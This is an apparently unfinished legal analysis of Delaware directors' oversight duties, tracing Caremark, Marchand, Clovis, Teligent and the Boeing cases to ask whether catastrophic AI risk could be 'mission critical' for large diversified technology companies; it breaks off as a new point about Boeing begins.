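# Is catastrophic AI risk "mission critical" for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon?

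## What directors must oversee and how stockholders can sue

The directors of an American company owe it a duty of oversight. They must try in good faith to set up a system that reports important risks to the board, and they must heed what it reports. Delaware courts, whose rulings shape this area of law, expect the most from directors where a risk is "mission critical". The state's Supreme Court established that phrase in 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which concerned a company that made only ice cream. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon between them sell advertising, software, cloud computing and groceries, and they also develop advanced AI models. No known ruling settles whether Alphabet's directors, for example, must watch the risk that a model from one division helps cause a disaster as closely as an ice cream maker's directors must watch food safety. Any answer has to come from how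 courts have treated other risks at other companies.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that such a model causes or enables mass casualties or damage on a very large scale. Statutes set their own thresholds. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. The Act uses "frontier model" only for models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

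### The duty of oversight

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in a case about Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer whose employees had broken antitrust law. It held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoers. Allen (1996), who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court for the state's corporate disputes, read that holding much more narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark was a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. It had pleaded guilty to mail fraud and owed about $250 million in all. Allen wrote that a director must attempt in good faith to make sure that an adequate information and reporting system exists, but he left the system's level of detail to the directors' business judgment.

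Although the decision is the source of a rule of liability, the court held nobody liable. Allen was deciding whether to approve a settlement, and he thought the claims against the directors were extremely weak. Experts had told the board that the contracts with doctors were contestable but lawful, lawyers usually reviewed the company's contracting guide each year, and employees had a confidential hotline for reporting illegal conduct. He wrote that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith, such as a board's utter failure to attempt a reasonable reporting system. He admitted that this was a high bar but argued that a lower one would make qualified people less willing to serve on boards.

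The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to file the reports of suspicious transactions that federal law requires, while two men used accounts at a Tennessee branch to run a Ponzi scheme. Under Holland's opinion, directors can be liable if they utterly failed to put any reporting system or controls in place, or if they had such a system and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

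That requirement of knowledge explains why the duty of oversight belongs to the duty of loyalty, which requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Holland placed it there because directors who knowingly ignore a duty to act are not acting in good faith, and he reasoned that nobody can be loyal to a company in bad faith. Missing a risk sounds more like a breach of the duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves and act prudently. Allen had mostly used the language of care, as Laster (2023) pointed out in *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters' Pension Trust Fund v. Walton*, a ruling about opioid sales at Walmart.

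The classification matters in practice because Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company use its charter to exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. AmSouth's charter had such a clause. Under one, directors who were grossly careless about a risk owe the company no damages, but directors who deliberately ignored it may owe a great deal.

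The AmSouth case shows how much room this leaves directors. The plaintiffs lost even though a federal agency had found that the bank's anti-money-laundering program "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The bank had a compliance officer who presented to the board every year, a compliance department with nineteen professionals and a board committee that reviewed the program every quarter, and the plaintiffs conceded that no warnings had reached the directors. Holland wrote that the plaintiffs were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith". By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI developer could receive regular safety reports and still not be liable for a disaster.

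Officers also owe a duty of oversight. In a 2023 McDonald's ruling, reproduced on Justia, the Court of Chancery held that an executive had to make a good-faith effort to get the information his job required and could not consciously ignore signs of coming harm.

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts generally judge directors' duties by the law of the state where a company is incorporated, wherever it does business. Caremark had its head office in Illinois and AmSouth in Alabama, but both were incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governed their directors' duties. The doctrine matters here because not all four technology companies are incorporated in Delaware.

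### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a company runs ferries, and safety law requires it to inspect every hull once a year. One of its boats goes two years without an inspection and sinks with passengers aboard. The company pays heavy fines and damages, which courts call the "corporate trauma", and a stockholder wants the directors to compensate the company for the loss. Which claim she can bring depends on what the directors knew and did.

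Perhaps the directors never tried to find out whether inspections were happening. No committee had the job, no manager had to report on it, and two years of minutes do not mention hulls. This is an information-systems claim, which lawyers also call "prong one". It works only for a central compliance risk, meaning a risk of lawbreaking that directors acting in good faith would monitor. Hull inspections at a ferry company surely qualify. Laster explained that if directors made no effort to monitor such a risk, a court may infer that they willfully blinded themselves.

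If the board instead learned from an internal audit that half the fleet had missed its inspection, and did nothing, the stockholder can bring a red-flags claim ("prong two") that the directors received a warning and consciously ignored it. She may also be able to bring an information-systems claim, since a warning can reach a board by luck or from a newspaper even if the company has no reporting system.

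A Massey claim requires worse conduct by the directors. In this version of the example, they know the boats are sailing illegally but keep them in service because withdrawing them in summer would cost more than the fines. Delaware law permits companies to pursue only lawful business by lawful acts, so directors who knowingly break the law for profit are disloyal even if the company makes money.

Directors may still take legal risks. Suppose the ferry company's lawyers advise that a new underwater camera survey probably satisfies the inspection rule, though the regulator might disagree. The board can adopt the survey, and the business judgment rule will protect the directors if the lawyers turn out to be wrong. That rule presumes that directors decide loyally, in good faith and on an informed basis. But if the lawyers advise that the company is breaking the inspection rule and that the regulator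 is too short-staffed to do much about it, a board that carries on acts in bad faith. Laster drew this line with a similar pair of hypothetical memos. The presumption also covers how a board responds to a warning, so a board that reads the audit and chooses a poor remedy has not acted in bad faith merely because the remedy failed.

In practice the three claims overlap. Well-advised directors do not record a decision to break the law in the minutes, so a court has to infer what they were thinking from what they did and failed to do over months or years. Laster saw the difference between the claims as one of degree.

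He also recognized that risks can grow. Because a board's time and attention are limited, it may reasonably decide at first that a risk does not deserve its own reporting system. Evidence can then build up until the risk passes what he called a tipping point and becomes a core compliance risk, after which the lack of a reporting system can support a claim. Because frontier AI is so new, the outcome of a claim could depend heavily on when a court thought that point had come.

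### How a stockholder gets into court

In the ferry case, both the loss and the claim against the directors belong to the company. The passengers and their families have separate claims under other law. A stockholder who wants to pursue the company's claim must bring a derivative suit, in which she sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. But the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, and its members may include the people she wants to sue.

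Delaware's answer is that she must either demand that the board sue, and show that it wrongfully refused, or else show demand futility, meaning that the board could not decide impartially. The stockholders of AmSouth, Walmart and Facebook all pleaded futility. The current test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), and it puts three questions about each director in turn:

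1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the board, the stockholder may sue without first asking the board to. Walmart had twelve directors when its stockholders sued, so they needed a yes for at least six.

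In the Facebook case, a pension fund sued over money the company spent on litigation about an abandoned plan to reclassify its stock. Of nine directors, the fund conceded that two could be impartial, and Facebook did not dispute on appeal that Mark Zuckerberg and two others could not. To reach five of the nine, the fund had to raise a reasonable doubt about two of the remaining four. It alleged, among other things, that Reed Hastings's company Netflix bought advertisements from Facebook and that Peter Thiel was Zuckerberg's close friend and mentor. The court held that these ties raised no reasonable doubt about either man's independence, and the suit failed.

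Directors seldom benefit personally from an oversight failure, so oversight suits usually depend on whether directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The Delaware Supreme Court held in the Facebook case that a claim of mere carelessness does not create that likelihood if the company's charter excuses carelessness, so the stockholder needs facts that suggest bad faith. It also matters who is on the board when the stockholder sues, because directors who joined after the harm occurred rarely face much risk of liability. As a result, courts usually discuss whether a board neglected an important risk when they decide whether the board or the stockholder controls the lawsuit.

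Delaware's rules require a derivative complaint to allege specific facts about why demand would be futile, so a stockholder needs those facts before she can question witnesses or compel the other side to hand over its files. Her main tool for getting them is a books-and-records demand under section 220 of the corporation statute, which lets stockholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company documents. Walmart's stockholders sent theirs in May 2020. The company rejected it entirely, they went to court, and that October a judge ordered Walmart to produce documents. They filed their 135-page complaint in September 2021.

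Documents missing from a company's production can hurt it as much as the ones it hands over. Walmart had certified that its production was complete, so when the files contained no record of a discussion that should have been recorded, Laster inferred that the discussion never took place. Walmart had also redacted so much text that often only a few words were left, and at that stage of the case he had to interpret the gaps in the stockholders' favor. Delaware amended section 220 in 2025, so the Walmart case reflects the older practice.

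The defendants will then move to dismiss. The judge assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true and draws every reasonable inference for the stockholder, without weighing evidence. If the complaint survives, the case goes on, and the directors may still show that the facts were different. Almost all the important oversight rulings, including the Walmart one, come from this stage, so they show how a court would view a set of allegations without establishing that any director did anything wrong.

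The claim that gave the Massey label its name never got to trial. An explosion at one of Massey's coal mines killed 29 workers in April 2010, and stockholders blamed the directors for failing to monitor mine safety. Massey then agreed to merge with a competitor. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, the stockholders asked the court to stop the deal, arguing that the board had failed to secure the value of the claims against the directors. The judge refused in 2011, though he found that the plaintiffs had probably stated a Caremark claim (Delaware Business Court Insider, 2011). The merger closed, and years later the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* ended the derivative claim, because stockholders who give up their shares in a merger lose the right to pursue such a claim.

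Most plaintiffs did not get even that far. Some Caremark claims did survive a motion to dismiss before 2019, although H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, an online law casebook, states that Delaware courts had long dismissed them all. Laster's list of surviving suits includes a 2009 case about financial fraud at the insurer AIG, and most of the suits on it involved fraud or knowing complicity. Plaintiffs had a harder time against a board that simply had no system for hearing about a vital risk, which was the kind of board the court faced in *Marchand*.

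## What "mission critical" means at a company with one product

At the start of 2015 Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made ice cream at three plants and sold it in 23 states, according to National Geographic. On February 13 its executives heard that listeria had been found in South Carolina. Listeria is a bacterium that is most dangerous to newborns, pregnant women, older people and people with weak immune systems. Three days later the company began retrieving ten products made on the same factory line, but it did not announce that it had sold a contaminated one, Fortune (2015) reported. Federal investigators matched the bacteria to an unsolved outbreak at a Wichita hospital, where five patients had caught listeria in 2014 and three had died. Four of the five had drunk milkshakes made with Blue Bell ice cream.

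In April Blue Bell recalled all its products and shut its production lines. In May it laid off about 1,450 employees and furloughed 1,400 more. The shutdown left it so short of cash that it had to accept a private equity investment that diluted existing stockholders, according to Justia's *Products Liability Opinion Summaries*. A stockholder then brought a derivative suit, alleging that the directors had never tried to monitor food safety.

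The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, but in June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote for the whole court, as Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) noted. Taking the complaint as true, he listed six failings at board level, which the law firm Hunton also discusses:

1. The board had no committee that dealt with food safety.
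2. No process required managers to keep the board informed about food-safety practices, risks or reports.
3. The board had no schedule for considering food-safety risks regularly, such as every quarter or twice a year.
4. Before the deaths, managers received reports that contained warnings ("red, or at least yellow, flags"), and the minutes gave no sign that they told the board.
5. Managers gave the board some favorable information about food safety but did not pass on important reports that were much less favorable.
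6. The minutes contained no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety.

Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on "operational issues", but they decided whether to bring up food safety. The court held that this was not enough. The duty of oversight "would be a chimera" (quoted in JD Supra) if a board could let management decide whether to report on such a vital subject.

Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" and ranked it above every other consumer safety or legal compliance issue at Blue Bell, in a passage quoted in Markel, Morduchowitz and Catalano's *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case*. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so it could thrive only if customers enjoyed the ice cream and trusted it to be safe, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* paraphrases his reasoning.

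### How the label works

Strine did not create a new duty, so a stockholder still has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, but a judge can infer this partly from how much the risk mattered. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes his statement that if a board made no effort to stay informed about "a compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", a court can infer that it did not make the good-faith effort the law requires.

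That inference is stronger when an innocent explanation is harder to believe. Boards have limited time, so directors who never discussed the company's parking permits were probably dealing with more important matters. That explanation is much less believable for directors of an ice cream company who never discussed whether the ice cream was safe. They must have known that safety mattered, so if they set up no way of hearing about it, a judge can reasonably conclude that the omission was deliberate. The lack of a board-level system is therefore stronger evidence of bad faith when the risk is mission critical.

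The "mission critical" label helps a stockholder much less when the board has tried to oversee the risk. Directors keep wide discretion to design a system that suits their company. It can include a relevant committee, regular reports to the board, or outside monitors, auditors and consultants (Simpson Thacher, 2020). Strine conceded that the duty of oversight "may not require as much as some commentators wish". In a 2021 case about cybersecurity at Marriott (also discussed by Markel and colleagues), the Court of Chancery agreed that the threat was growing but dismissed the suit because the directors had made a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system.

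### Clovis and the role of outside regulation

Clovis Oncology had no products on the market in 2014 and ran entirely on investors' money. It had three cancer drugs in development, but its prospects depended largely on one, a lung cancer treatment called Roci. AstraZeneca was developing a rival drug, Tagrisso, and the two companies were racing for approval in a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year.

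The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a drug's developer to agree in advance on a protocol for its clinical trial, including how it will measure success. Clovis chose a widely used standard called RECIST. According to the complaint, a patient counts as responding to a drug under RECIST only if a second scan confirms that the tumor has shrunk, but Clovis's managers also counted unconfirmed responses.

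The complaint also described what the directors had seen. In June 2014 managers told them that the response rate was 58 percent and would improve as patients had their second and third scans, which implied that some responses were still unconfirmed. A later slide marked the rate "Unconfirmed". In July 2015 the whole board signed a prospectus that gave a rate of 60 percent, and Clovis raised more than $316 million. That November the company announced that the confirmed rate was as low as 28 to 34 percent. Its shares immediately lost 70 percent of their value, or more than $1 billion.

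The Court of Chancery ruled on the stockholders' suit less than four months after *Marchand*. Slights (2019), in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, rejected the information-systems claim because a board committee was responsible for compliance with FDA rules and the board reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting. He let the red-flags claim proceed, and on that claim the importance of the risk affected what he expected directors to notice. He wrote that warnings have to be visible to a careful observer, one "whose gaze is fixed on the company's mission critical regulatory issues". Directors of a company with forty drugs might overlook the word "unconfirmed" on a slide. But the Clovis directors spent hours of their meetings on Roci, and several had run or financed drug companies, so Slights could infer that they understood the word.

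Even so, he thought the stockholders would find it hard to prove that the directors had caused the loss. Roci may not have worked, in which case better oversight would not have saved it.

Lawyers often quote Slights's statement in his opinion that a board must exercise its oversight "more rigorously" where "externally imposed regulations govern its 'mission critical' operations". This sets two conditions: the operation must be central to the company, and outside rules must govern it. A studio that sells a single video game depends on people enjoying it, but no regulator requires the game to be enjoyable, so it meets only the first condition. A bank's staff canteen meets only the second, because it must obey food hygiene law but the bank does not depend on it. A stockholder also cannot satisfy the conditions by combining two unrelated facts, such as that a company depends on its cloud computing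 business and that it must obey minimum wage law.

The second condition is less strict than it looks because, at least in this case, outside regulation included a standard that the company had picked and a regulator then enforced. Clovis could have chosen a protocol that didn't use RECIST, but the FDA would not approve a drug whose developer had departed from the agreed protocol.

The sentence is also a trial judge's interpretation of *Marchand*, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Clovis* (2019) makes clear, and it does not bind the Delaware Supreme Court. The firm represented most of the Clovis directors. Within a few pages, Slights himself applied "mission critical" loosely to operations, regulatory issues and Roci itself. These are different things, because a vital product can carry many legal risks that are not vital. Even if AI models were mission critical to Microsoft's business,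 not every risk from them would necessarily be mission critical.

### Teligent

Teligent, a New Jersey company, made generic creams and injectable drugs. It sold more than one product, but all of them had to comply with FDA rules on manufacturing, laboratory controls and testing. Between 2016 and 2021 the FDA sent it several letters about problems inspectors had found, and the company filed for bankruptcy six weeks after the last one.

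The administrator who took charge of the company's affairs then took over a stockholder's derivative suit and pursued the claims directly. According to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*, this spared him from having to show demand futility and gave him full access to the company's internal records, including emails.

In September 2025, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery allowed the information-systems claim to proceed. The board had no committee for FDA compliance, and its audit committee dealt only with securities rules. The directors pointed to occasional updates from managers, but McCormick held, much as Strine had, that a board cannot let management choose whether to report on central compliance risks. Teligent had hired two outside firms to advise it on fixing its problems, but that did not give the board its own reporting system.

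She dismissed the red-flags claim. The FDA's letters had reached the board, but managers often played them down, and the chief executive told one meeting that he did not expect them to affect future approvals. The complaint therefore suggested that the directors had not understood how serious the problem was. The result was the reverse in *Clovis*, where the board had a system and allegedly ignored what the system showed. McCormick recognized that the two claims can undermine each other, because the more completely a board failed to set up a system, the harder it is to show that the directors understood the warnings.

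McCormick kept the claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who had allegedly known about the FDA's findings and failed to report them to the board. She dismissed the oversight claim against the chief financial officer because FDA compliance was not one of his core responsibilities.

The case is still going. In June 2026 the remaining defendants asked for permission to seek judgment without a trial, arguing that the administrator's own documents showed that they did not "utterly fail" to set up a reporting system. In August, McCormick (2026) refused permission on that point in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* because the facts were in dispute, but let them argue that some claims came too late. A trial could show whether the "mission critical" label still helps a plaintiff once directors can testify about what they knew. Bloomberg Government's *Bankrupt Teligent Wins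 Round Against Board That Oversaw Collapse* (2025) describes lack of oversight as a notoriously hard theory to win on.

### Related kinds of risk

People often use "mission critical" to mean simply "very serious". In oversight law it has a narrower meaning, which the ferry company can illustrate.

Suppose the company employs hundreds of seasonal crew members and must by law pay them overtime. Directors acting in good faith would want to know whether it does, because one payroll mistake could affect the entire crew. Unpaid overtime is a central compliance risk, but it is not mission critical, because the boats can carry passengers safely even if the company underpays the crew. The back pay and fines might also be too small to matter to investors or endanger the company.

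Roughly speaking, a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell shares. A government plan to build a bridge that would take a fifth of a ferry company's passengers is material, even though the company would survive and would not be breaking any law. Other risks could destroy the company without being material. A tsunami might sink the whole fleet in harbor, but investors can reasonably ignore that risk if a tsunami strikes that coast only once in ten thousand years.

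Hull safety is mission critical because the company's business is carrying people across water. It would still be mission critical if the company had so many boats and such good insurance that a sinking would barely affect its share price. Whether a risk is mission critical depends on how it relates to what the company does, so evidence that an AI model could kill thousands of people or bankrupt its developer would not be enough to show that the risk is mission critical.

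Hull safety is also a central compliance risk, because the law requires inspections. If Slights's two conditions are both necessary, every mission-critical risk is also a central compliance risk. Judges use the terms almost interchangeably when the legal risk concerns the main product, as Strine did for food safety and McCormick did for FDA compliance. Cybersecurity at a software company such as SolarWinds is the most likely example of a mission-critical risk that does not come from breaking the law, but it is unclear how far courts will accept it.

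At Blue Bell, food safety fitted all four descriptions. The law regulated it, the business depended on it, investors would have cared about it, and a failure nearly ruined the company. Because all four were present, the case cannot show which were necessary. H2O includes a similar question about whether it mattered to the outcome that customers were harmed, or that the company may have broken food safety rules.

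### Was having one product essential?

Blue Bell's single product clearly mattered to Strine's reasoning, and some readers treat it as part of the test. Slights inserted "monoline" in square brackets when he quoted the phrase about an issue "intrinsically critical" to a company's business. King (2021), in *Marchand v. Barnhill's Impact on the Duty of Oversight*, argued that the decision introduced two new factors: whether a company is monoline and whether it is heavily regulated. Markel and colleagues doubt that the decision changed the law much.

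Strine's wording suggests that a single product was not a requirement. The word "monoline" does not appear in the original phrase that Slights altered. Strine described a duty to monitor "the corporation's central compliance risks", in the plural, before discussing Blue Bell. He also wrote that food safety "has to be one of the most central issues at the company", which allows for other central issues.

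*Clovis* supports the same reading. Slights wrote that the duty to set up and monitor a system applies "especially" when a monoline company operates in a highly regulated industry, which implies that it applies to other companies too. He also treated Clovis as monoline even though it had three drugs in development.

The better view is that having one product made the case easy. A judge needs little evidence to conclude that the directors of an ice cream company knew food safety was vital. Directors of a company with a dozen businesses can plausibly say they spent their time on something else, so a stockholder would need specific facts to answer them, such as board papers describing the risk as critical or repeated demands from a regulator. King's account fits this view because she described the two factors as ways of identifying an essential compliance concern. But Strine had no reason to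 decide how the idea applies to a diversified company, and *Marchand* gives little guidance on how important one business must be to the whole company.

Later rulings have not supplied a fixed test. Delaware courts have given "no clear yardstick" for what counts as mission critical, according to *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, by the Safra Center for Ethics at Harvard. The center sorts the cases into three groups:

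- legal compliance in the core business of a company with one segment
- legal compliance in a key operation of a company with several segments, where a failure contradicts the company's central purpose and impairs its ability to do business
- risks outside binding law that are widespread, that concern something the company relies on to an extraordinary degree, and that non-binding standards tell companies to address

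The groups are useful as a list of possibilities, but the center's sorting is unreliable. It lists Clovis as having several segments, although Slights treated the company as monoline, and it lists Boeing as having one, although Boeing had four when its stockholders sued.

King proposed a more flexible test, based on whether a company makes only one product or has one that is "particularly significant" to its success, and whether one main outside regulator governs the business. A company with many products could meet that test if one of them mattered enough. Her example was Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

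## Boeing: four business segments and one safety risk

The first of those airliners, flown by Lion Air, crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The second, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed the following March, killing 157. The position of the 737 MAX's engines tended to pitch its nose up, so Boeing had added software to push the nose back down, and in both crashes this software drove the plane down. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not adequately explained it to pilots or regulators.

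Boeing lost billions of dollars in value, and stockholders brought a derivative suit. On September 7, 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claims against the directors to proceed in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the facts were still allegations.

Unlike Blue Bell, Boeing had four business segments. Commercial Airplanes made airliners, while Defense, Space & Security made military aircraft, satellites and weapons. Global Services maintained aircraft and sold parts, and Boeing Capital financed customers' purchases. Commercial Airplanes brought in about 61.7 percent of revenue in 2017 and 45 percent in 2019. The 2019 figure is lower partly because regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX that March, which stopped Boeing from delivering it. The 2017 figure therefore better reflects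 the company's business when its directors were allegedly neglecting safety.

### The suit over the crashes

Zurn's reasons for allowing the information-systems claim closely follow Strine's list of failings at Blue Bell. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The Audit Committee was in charge of risk but concentrated on financial risk. It also had a general duty to oversee Boeing's risk management, but Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) reads the ruling as holding that such broad language was not enough and that the board's arrangements had to address airplane safety specifically. The full board did not regularly discuss airplane safety, although several airlines' boards had committees for it.

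Boeing also had a company-wide process for identifying risks and reporting them upward, but that process did not address airplane safety. Directors of a diversified company are especially likely to depend on such a process because they cannot follow every division closely. It may work well for risks that managers can easily compare in dollars, such as a late delivery or a lost contract, and still miss the possibility that a product will kill people. Under Zurn's ruling, a board cannot rely on a general risk process that leaves out the company's mission-critical risk.

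Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but they chose when to do so, and what they passed on was mostly favorable or about strategy. Employees' complaints to managers about the safety of the 737 MAX never reached the directors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but Zurn did not accept that a product's apparent compliance with regulations showed that the board was overseeing its safety.

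Zurn looked to what the directors said after the crashes for evidence that they knew they were neglecting their duty. David Calhoun, the lead director, had given interviews about how the board oversaw the 737 MAX, and she inferred that he had described oversight that never happened. Someone who falsely claims to have done a job probably knows that he should have done it. The directors disputed her account in the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification*, stressing that she had ruled on a partial record. They said they were confident about what the full record, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's interviews, would show. The case settled before a trial could test the inference.

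Zurn also allowed a red-flags claim based on the Lion Air crash, in which 189 people died on one of Boeing's newest planes. The board knew about the crash without needing a reporting system. According to the complaint, the directors treated it as an anomaly that might cause bad publicity and lawsuits, and they put off an internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs. The model stayed in service until the second crash. The Boeing plaintiffs avoided the problem that defeated the red-flags claim at Teligent because this warning was unmistakable.

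Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, so the board kept control over whether to sue them. She also dismissed the stockholders' claim that the board should have fired Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, for cause instead of letting him retire with unvested stock awards. The terms of a chief executive's departure are ordinarily a business decision. The surviving claims were about the directors' oversight of airplane safety.

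The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing. It was one of the largest settlements ever in a derivative suit, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), an article on TheCorporateCounsel.net. The settlement also included changes to Boeing's board governance. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) lists an independent Aerospace Safety Committee and a commitment to have at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety.

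### The suit over the door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew off the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an exit the airline does not need. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed four bolts to open the plug and repair rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back. None of them had experience with door plugs. They did not carry out a quality inspection or record that they had removed anything.

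The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 planes a month, and its audit alleged 97 instances of noncompliance. In 2021, Boeing had avoided prosecution over the 737 MAX by agreeing to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation, and to improve its compliance program. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken that agreement, and stockholders sued again.

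The plaintiffs lost this time when Zurn (2026) dismissed the whole suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on August 13. She had joined the Delaware Supreme Court by then but sat as a trial judge for the case. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that the dismissal was with prejudice, which means the plaintiffs cannot file the same claims again.

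This time the same judge reached the opposite result on the same hazard at the same company, because the board had behaved differently. At every meeting, the board discussed airplane safety and managers presented an update on safety and quality in Commercial Airplanes. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the Audit Committee received a yearly report on the main compliance risks. With so much reporting in place, the stockholders relied on red flags, filling 95 pages of their complaint with warnings that the board had allegedly seen.

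Zurn thought this approach would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty." If every report about a problem were a red flag, the best-informed directors would face the greatest risk of liability. She gave several reasons why the warnings in the complaint did not suggest bad faith:

- Many described business risks. After the pandemic, for example, Boeing had an inexperienced workforce and trouble recruiting.
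- Some did not tell the directors what was wrong. The board knew that the FAA had sent Boeing notices about compliance, but the complaint did not show that it knew they concerned records of removed parts.
- Others came with an account of what managers were doing about the problem. Employees had been "stamping" manufacturing steps as complete when they had not followed the rules. Managers reported new training and better tools, so Zurn did not think the board needed to step in.
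- Several had no demonstrated connection to the missing bolts, such as reports about debris left inside aircraft or weak control over tools.

Zurn's treatment of stamping is generous to the directors. In 2023 managers told them that the problem was no better than in 2021 and that the company's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement." A stricter judge might have asked how many years a board can accept such reports. But Zurn was looking for deliberate neglect, and directors who keep receiving plans to fix a problem can believe in good faith that the company is fixing it.

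The stockholders also brought something close to a Massey claim, alleging that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions and noted that the complaint described managers delaying production increases when defects or regulators made that necessary. The stockholders had not alleged that the targets themselves broke the law.

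The stockholders had described airplane safety and regulatory compliance as "mission-critical areas." Zurn did not question the description, but their case still failed. She repeated a line from *Clovis* that even for mission-critical operations the duty of oversight "does not demand omniscience." As Debevoise observes, the first suit had survived because the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and no regular reports on it. Boeing later had both, so calling the risk mission critical added little to the stockholders' case.

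### Did Boeing's other businesses matter?

In 2021 Zurn called airplane safety "essential and mission critical" to Boeing's business and noted that outside regulation governed it. Those are the two conditions Slights set out in *Clovis*. In a footnote, Zurn also repeated language from *Marchand* with the word "[monoline]" inserted, although Boeing plainly had more than one line of business.

She did not explain how that language applied to a company with four segments, weigh Commercial Airplanes against the rest of Boeing, or ask how large a business must be before its safety risks become mission critical for the parent company. The opinion does not record the defendants arguing that Boeing's other businesses reduced what the board had to do about airplane safety. They may have thought the argument would sound terrible after 346 deaths. The 2026 opinion does not weigh the segments either.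 Lawyers can cite both rulings as examples of a diversified company with a mission-critical risk, but neither decides how diversification affects the test.

The 2021 ruling can be read to mean that courts will treat a dominant segment like a single product. Commercial Airplanes brought in well over half of Boeing's revenue before the crashes. The "[monoline]" footnote fits this reading, since Zurn may have used the word to mean that Boeing was essentially an airplane company. So does her focus on what was critical to "Boeing's business" as a whole. King's suggestion that one product can be "particularly significant" to a company with many products would lead to the same result.

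If a segment must be dominant to count, though, the ruling provides no test for dominance. Revenue alone would be a strange test, because the crashes helped push Commercial Airplanes below half of Boeing's revenue. A rule that required a majority would therefore have relaxed the board's duty just after the crashes. A fixed percentage of revenue would also ignore profits, growth plans and how much one segment depends on another.

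The ruling can also be read to mean that safety is mission critical for any widely used product whose failure kills people, whatever its share of revenue. Zurn's reasoning supports this reading more directly. She compared airplane safety with food safety at Blue Bell, pointed to the outside regulation and then examined what the board had done about safety. She did not rely on a revenue figure. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, likewise place the ruling in a series of product-safety cases about companies' "core risks."

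Taken literally, this second reading would cover too much. A chain of hardware stores sells ladders, gas heaters and chainsaws, all of which can kill a customer. Its directors should care about product safety, but few people would expect them to set up a separate board-level reporting system for ladders. Zurn said that airplane safety was critical *to Boeing's business*, not that the danger to passengers was enough on its own. Her wording leaves open how much a dangerous product has to matter to the company that sells it.

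The two readings would give different answers if Boeing had also owned an elevator manufacturer that brought in 2 percent of its revenue. Elevators are heavily regulated, millions of people use them, and a failure can kill everyone inside. A court that required a dominant segment would probably say elevator safety was not mission critical for Boeing, while a court that looked only at the danger to the public would say it was. We can't tell from the actual case which answer is right, because airliners were both Boeing's largest business and a product that could kill hundreds of people at once.

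I would add a third fact about Boeing that neither reading captures.

 

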